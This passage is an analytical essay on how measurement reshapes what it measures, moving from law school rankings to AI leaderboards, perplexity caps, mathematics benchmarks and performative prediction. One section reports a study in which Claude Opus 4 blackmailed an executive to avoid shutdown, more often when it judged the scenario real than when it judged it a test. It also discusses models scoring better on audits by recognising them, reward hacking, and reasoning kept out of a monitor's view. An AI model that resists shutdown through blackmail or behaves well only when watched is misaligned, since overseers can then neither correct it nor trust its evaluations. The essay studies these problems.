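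Much of this can happen before anyone games the rankings. For example, an evening school might train public defenders while a research university's law school trains corporate lawyers. Without a ranking, an applicant choosing between them has to decide what kind of lawyer she wants to be. Once a ranking is published, she can simply check which school is higher. The schools are now competitors, with one ranked below the other, even though neither has yet shifted scholarship money or chased up graduates to improve its position, and every figure may be honest. Espeland describes a "weird reversal of power" that followed at the real schools. Deans could not control who applied, so they had to pay close attention to the choices of applicants, who had seemed the least powerful people involved.

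The relation between these two schools is new. Neither Campbell's law nor Goodhart's law covers this step, because nobody has corrupted an indicator and no existing relation has broken down.

### Mechanisms or labels?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that it explains anything. "Self-fulfilling prophecy" may be just a name for beliefs that come true, and "commensuration" just a name for what a ranking does. Saying that rankings change schools through commensuration would then only restate the effect, like saying that a pill brings sleep through sedation.

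The objection is weaker against the self-fulfilling prophecy. In the applicant loop, a higher rank changes applicants' choices, those choices change the entering class, and the class changes the next rank. Researchers can check each link separately, and any of them could turn out to be missing. Biggs also supplies a test for the whole chain, which is whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. Researchers answered that question for songs in the music experiment. They can't easily assign law school ranks at random, so the evidence for schools is less direct, but the claim is causal and could be false.

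The case for calling commensuration a mechanism is weaker. Kaidesoja (2022), in *A theoretical framework for explaining the paradox of university rankings*, uses "commensuration" for the whole process of designing, producing and publishing a ranking. He reserves "mechanism" for the processes that the published results set off, including self-fulfilling prophecies, the manipulation of data and the Matthew effect, in which those with high status gain further advantages because of it. This distinction seems better, because commensuration makes the reactions possible but doesn't by itself determine them.

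Its separate claims can still be tested. Researchers could show one group of applicants the exact ranks and another group the same schools sorted into bands of twenty. If exact positions matter, the first group should prefer the school ranked 12th to the one ranked 15th more strongly than the second group does.

Espeland partly meets the objection in her 2016 article, where she argues for identifying specific causal mechanisms. One of these is reverse engineering, in which a school breaks its rank down into components and works on those it can most easily control. She expects more manipulation where the rewards are large and public and the gap between the number and the goal is wide. She expects more genuine improvement where people accept the measure as legitimate, have time to change things and get credit for effort as well as results. The 2007 framework lacked predictions like these. They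 don't form a general theory, and Espeland doesn't seem to want one. In *What's New with Numbers?*, a review of research on quantification, Mennicken and Espeland (2019) warn against "unifying accounts".

The five ideas compare as follows:

| Idea | What changes | Who reacts | What happens to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell's law | The indicator and the work it monitors | People whom others judge by the indicator | It falls |
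| Goodhart's law | A statistical relation that someone uses for control | Anyone whose behaviour the relation depended on | It tends to fall |
| Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy | The situation that the belief describes | People who hold the belief, and those they affect | A false belief becomes true |
| Commensuration | Which things people compare, and how | Anyone who uses the number | No fixed direction |
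| Reactivity | The behaviour of the measured and of their audiences | Both groups | It can fall, rise or stay the same |

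## What does reactivity explain about AI metrics that Goodhart's law does not?

Goodhart's law explains much of what goes wrong with AI leaderboards, the public tables that rank AI systems, without any need for sociology. This is especially true of the 2018 version by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail the people who rely on it.

*Regressional* failure occurs because choosing the highest score also selects for good luck. If luck accounts for half the variation in a group of models' scores, a model that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. *Extremal* failure occurs when a relation that holds in the ordinary range breaks outside it. People may prefer a full answer to a very short one, yet a model tuned hard for their approval may produce pages of padding. *Causal* failure comes from mistaking a symptom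 for a cause. Good programmers tend to comment their code, but training a model to add comments won't make its programs work. *Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own aims, such as a company that trains its model on the test questions because a high score helps sell the model.

### A leaderboard case that Goodhart's law covers

The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by having users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

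A company can benefit from this through luck alone. Suppose the 27 versions are equally good, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, even if every vote is honest. This is regressional failure, and it is also adversarial because the company chose to exploit it. Meta also entered a version tuned for conversation that differed substantially from the one it released.

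Singh and colleagues also found that companies had unequal access to the site's data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it, OpenAI 20.4%, and 83 models with downloadable weights a combined 29.7%. In their experiments, training on such data raised performance on arena-style questions by up to 112% in relative terms. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, including a simulation of how much private testing helps, but this dispute affects only the size of the advantage. Goodhart's law already explains why the published score misleads, and calling the companies' behaviour "reactivity" adds nothing.

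### A speed limit for AI

Late in 2026 OpenAI proposed a use of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, that would give developers a reason to want a worse score. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks.

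On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They described perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss was "an excellent research tool" but had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

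Gaming a metric is adversarial Goodhart. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists ways that Kaplan thinks a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. For example, it could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a cruder example. A model that can never output the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, though perhaps not subtler ones.

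Kaplan's complaint about what the number omits is different. 机器之心 reports the figures he used, which pair OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

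Lower loss means better prediction, so a cap on pretraining would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Reinforcement learning accounted for most of that difference in capability. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Goodhart's law can't explain this gap, because OpenAI trained all four models before anyone proposed a cap. The problem is validity, since a measurement taken before reinforcement learning misses the effects of that training. Commensuration becomes relevant only when people treat the number as a model's IQ, because they are putting very different abilities on one scale. Kaplan's own yardstick does this too, since somebody has to decide how much weight a composite index gives mathematics relative to coding.

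The proposal has already made the labs easier to compare, before any has agreed to a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic and every other leading lab to publish its scores, ideally in a comparable form. Within days Kaplan published Anthropic's, "responding in kind" to Pachocki. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but readers can't yet compare the two directly because the companies measured them on different text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared dataset. If one does, the labs will have a ranking that didn't exist in October, and a lab's position in it may matter to investors and recruits even if no one ever sets a cap.

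Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which they might apply heavily to smaller, cheaper pretrained models. A lab that did this would report its loss honestly but would be moving resources, as the law schools did with their scholarships.

Goodhart's law correctly predicts that the relation between loss and capability would weaken under a cap, as labs improved their models by an uncapped route, much as British banks once arranged credit in forms that a limit on deposits didn't cover. But the law doesn't predict where the effort would go, which Kaplan sees as the main danger. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards. A mistake in one reward can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task, and Kaplan links flawed environments to some recent incidents. OpenAI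 worries instead about lowering loss, because models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Kaplan concedes this but thinks better monitors can compensate. It remains unclear which route is safer, and that question matters more to the case for a cap than whether loss stays a good measure.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% as fast as the open weight frontier* gives some evidence of how much progress is possible through the uncapped route. At fixed perplexity, models with downloadable weights improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that applied to the leading labs, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. However, developers were free to improve both stages during the period studied. Under a cap they would have a stronger reason to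 spend on reinforcement learning, so progress at fixed perplexity could be faster than Ivanov measured. He is unsure that the estimate would hold in those conditions.

Developers might also keep discovering better pretraining methods and save them for later. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could then catch up very quickly if it broke the limit or if the limit were loosened. They still favour a cap, because even a temporary delay provides extra time and auditors could improve an imperfect rule. So a measure may still be worth using even if we expect people to react to it.

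### The Fields medallists' complaint

In the perplexity dispute, the labs being measured are also the ones who would react, whereas in mathematics most of the people who object to a benchmark are not the ones it measures. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems in many fields, but they objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark.

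刘 (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, reports the medallists' argument that solving a problem is both a tool for understanding and a proxy for it. A solution used to bring new methods, which mathematicians then explained to each other and simplified until students could learn them. When companies produce answers quickly, they may leave no time to write the work up properly, identify the new ideas or credit earlier research. In their declaration, the medallists also expressed concern for students, whose teachers set problems to develop their abilities, not because anyone needs the answers.

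The part about proxies nearly restates Goodhart's law. The number of solved problems used to indicate growing understanding, and it indicates less once companies pursue solutions for their own sake. But the companies use the problems to measure what their models can do, and the problems are still good measures of that. A correct proof of a famous conjecture shows great mathematical ability whether or not any human has learned from it. Campbell's law doesn't fit well either, because the benchmark is used to monitor AI models, while the alleged damage is to mathematicians.

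Reactivity draws attention to those bystanders, but it doesn't explain all the harm. If AI solved the same problems and nobody kept score, automation would still give students less reason to struggle with them. The haste is easier to attribute to measurement, because a company gains little from announcing a proof a month early unless someone tracks who was first. The declaration draws on its signatories' knowledge of their profession and doesn't estimate how many students have been put off or how many ideas have gone uncredited, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

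*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already depend on proofs too long for any one of them to absorb, and many people may have to work together to interpret what an AI system produces. Nguyen works for one of the companies under criticism, but he identifies a way the medallists could be wrong. If mathematicians find plenty to learn in AI proofs, the competition to solve problems may produce more understanding than it destroys.

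### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can also behave differently in a test than outside it, which is close to what Campbell meant by a reactive measure in 1957. Calling this reactivity stretches a definition that refers to people, but the researcher has the same problem because the measurement changes what she is trying to measure.

Lynch and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested this in *Agentic Misalignment*. They placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut it down, and gave it emails revealing his affair. They also told it to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. The researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so something else about those runs may explain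 part of the difference.

The same difficulty affects a more recent measurement that Kaplan used in the argument over perplexity. Anthropic audited four models that had gone through the same later stages of training and scored them for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. 机器之心 reports that the scores fell as the underlying pretrained models grew stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan took this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretraining makes a model easier to align, but he acknowledged that Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being evaluated. Fable 5.2 may therefore have scored low because it behaves better, because it recognises audits better, or both.

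This failure can occur the first time anyone runs a test, before any decision depends on the result, so Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain it. If developers then choose among training methods by audit score, they may favour methods that produce models good at spotting audits, and Goodhart's law applies too. Campbell's older idea is enough to explain both problems without Espeland and Sauder's framework, since neither involves a public ranking or an audience of applicants or employers.

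### Eight researchers and a structural argument

Espeland and Sauder found that rankings remade law schools. If rankings have the same effect in AI, researchers there should show signs of it. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, most of them doctoral students, about how they chose language models. Three worked on natural language processing, two on human-computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area.

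Most of the eight interviewees distrusted leaderboards. Seven knew that companies could train models to do well on fixed benchmarks, and one brought up Meta's private testing. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that the interviewees distrusted the rankings but still used them as rough aids, for example to narrow down a long list of models. This conclusion can't describe all eight equally well, since five had barely heard of leaderboards before the study and only three talked about using them as a filter. The interviewers also showed everyone examples of leaderboards, so some of the distrust may have formed during the interviews.

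Seven of the eight participants relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted. One estimated that 90% of their use came from recommendations. Rankings seem to have had little direct influence, but the study didn't trace where the recommendations came from. A colleague who checks a leaderboard every week could spread its influence through a laboratory where no one else looks at it.

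The best support for reactivity comes from the three language researchers, who all said that reviewers expected comparisons with the highest-scoring models. One said that reviewers sometimes asked why a paper hadn't used larger models, which a university group couldn't afford to run. A researcher has to spend time and money on the comparison even if he thinks the scores are nearly worthless, much as deans had to attend to a ranking they considered illegitimate. Goodhart's law explains little about his behavior or that of the reviewer, who may have no score of her own to improve.

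But the researchers in the other areas reported no such pressure. Privacy researchers, for instance, judge a paper by its formal guarantees, so a model's rank hardly matters to them. Leaderboards therefore seem to have power where researchers in a field use them to judge work, and no leaderboard dominates computer science as one ranking dominated law schools. The study included only one to three people from each area, so it suggests this contrast but can't establish it. It also included no one who builds leading models at a large company, where the rewards for a high score are greatest.

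Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, make the much broader claim that benchmarks help determine which systems people build, because labs that beat the best existing score gain citations, users and public trust. Competing is expensive, so these rewards go increasingly to rich companies, and smaller labs and less powerful groups of users lose influence over what AI becomes. Branford and Kraft call this a structural injustice, a term they borrow from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Such an injustice can arise without cheating, from many choices that are each defensible. For example, a reviewer can reasonably ask for a comparison with the best model, but many such requests together can push poorer universities out of a subject.

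OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, kept the partnership secret until o3 came out, and only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. This arrangement made cheating possible, and it shows that a company can gain influence over a measure of its own work. It doesn't show that the benchmark changed what OpenAI built, since the company may have wanted a model that was good at mathematics anyway.

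Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that many highly visible benchmarks only mislead the public and exclude outsiders. Models that did well on mathematics benchmarks went on to solve open problems, as even the medallists accept, so at least some of those scores reflected real ability. Their structural argument still stands, because an accurate benchmark can concentrate money and prestige as effectively as a poor one. But it lacks evidence of research that benchmarks discouraged, such as projects that researchers abandoned because no leaderboard would reward them. One of the language researchers in the interview study reacted in the opposite way, looking for problems that the leaderboards ignored.

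### Performative prediction

Machine learning has its own theory of such feedback, which is a more serious rival to reactivity than Goodhart's law is. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that fix its predictions, and let *D*(θ) be the distribution of data that results once people have reacted to those predictions. Let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the model's loss on a case *z*. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

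θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ*).

In words, if someone deploys θ*, waits for people to react and then retrains the model on the new data, she gets θ* again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. The condition therefore requires people's reactions to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model.

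Suppose a magazine predicts the quality of a law school's next class on a scale of 0 to 100, using a squared-error loss for which γ and β both equal 1. Because applicants trust the magazine, the class's quality is 35 plus half the published prediction, so ε is 0.5. If the magazine publishes 60, the class scores 65. If it then publishes 65, the next class scores 67.5, and the figures approach 70. At 70 the prediction is exactly right, partly because the magazine published it. Predictions that start at 80 also approach 70. If each published point instead raised the class's score by more than a point, the predictions would move further from the stable value each year.

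The model describes a self-fulfilling loop and gives a precise condition for when it converges, which Espeland and Sauder never did. It can also represent gaming, since applicants who change their data to get a better prediction also change the data distribution *D*(θ). For working out whether a feedback loop will converge, Perdomo and colleagues' mathematics is therefore more useful than the 2007 framework.

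The theory, however, assumes a known set of outcomes, a fixed loss and a given *D*(θ). It doesn't explain why people react as they do. The recorded data can be the same whether a school's scores rise because better students apply or because the school misreports them. The theory also doesn't explain how the schools came to be placed on one scale, and it doesn't count harm to people whose outcomes aren't in the data. In the basic version, people respond only to the current model, not to earlier ones, though later papers relax that assumption.

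A modeller can add variables, but first she has to know which ones matter. Espeland and Sauder learned about the careers offices' new work by interviewing people at the schools, and it would not have appeared in the magazine's data. Similarly, under a cap on perplexity, a modeller who recorded only loss and capability might be unable to distinguish a lab that checked its reinforcement-learning rewards carefully from one that didn't.
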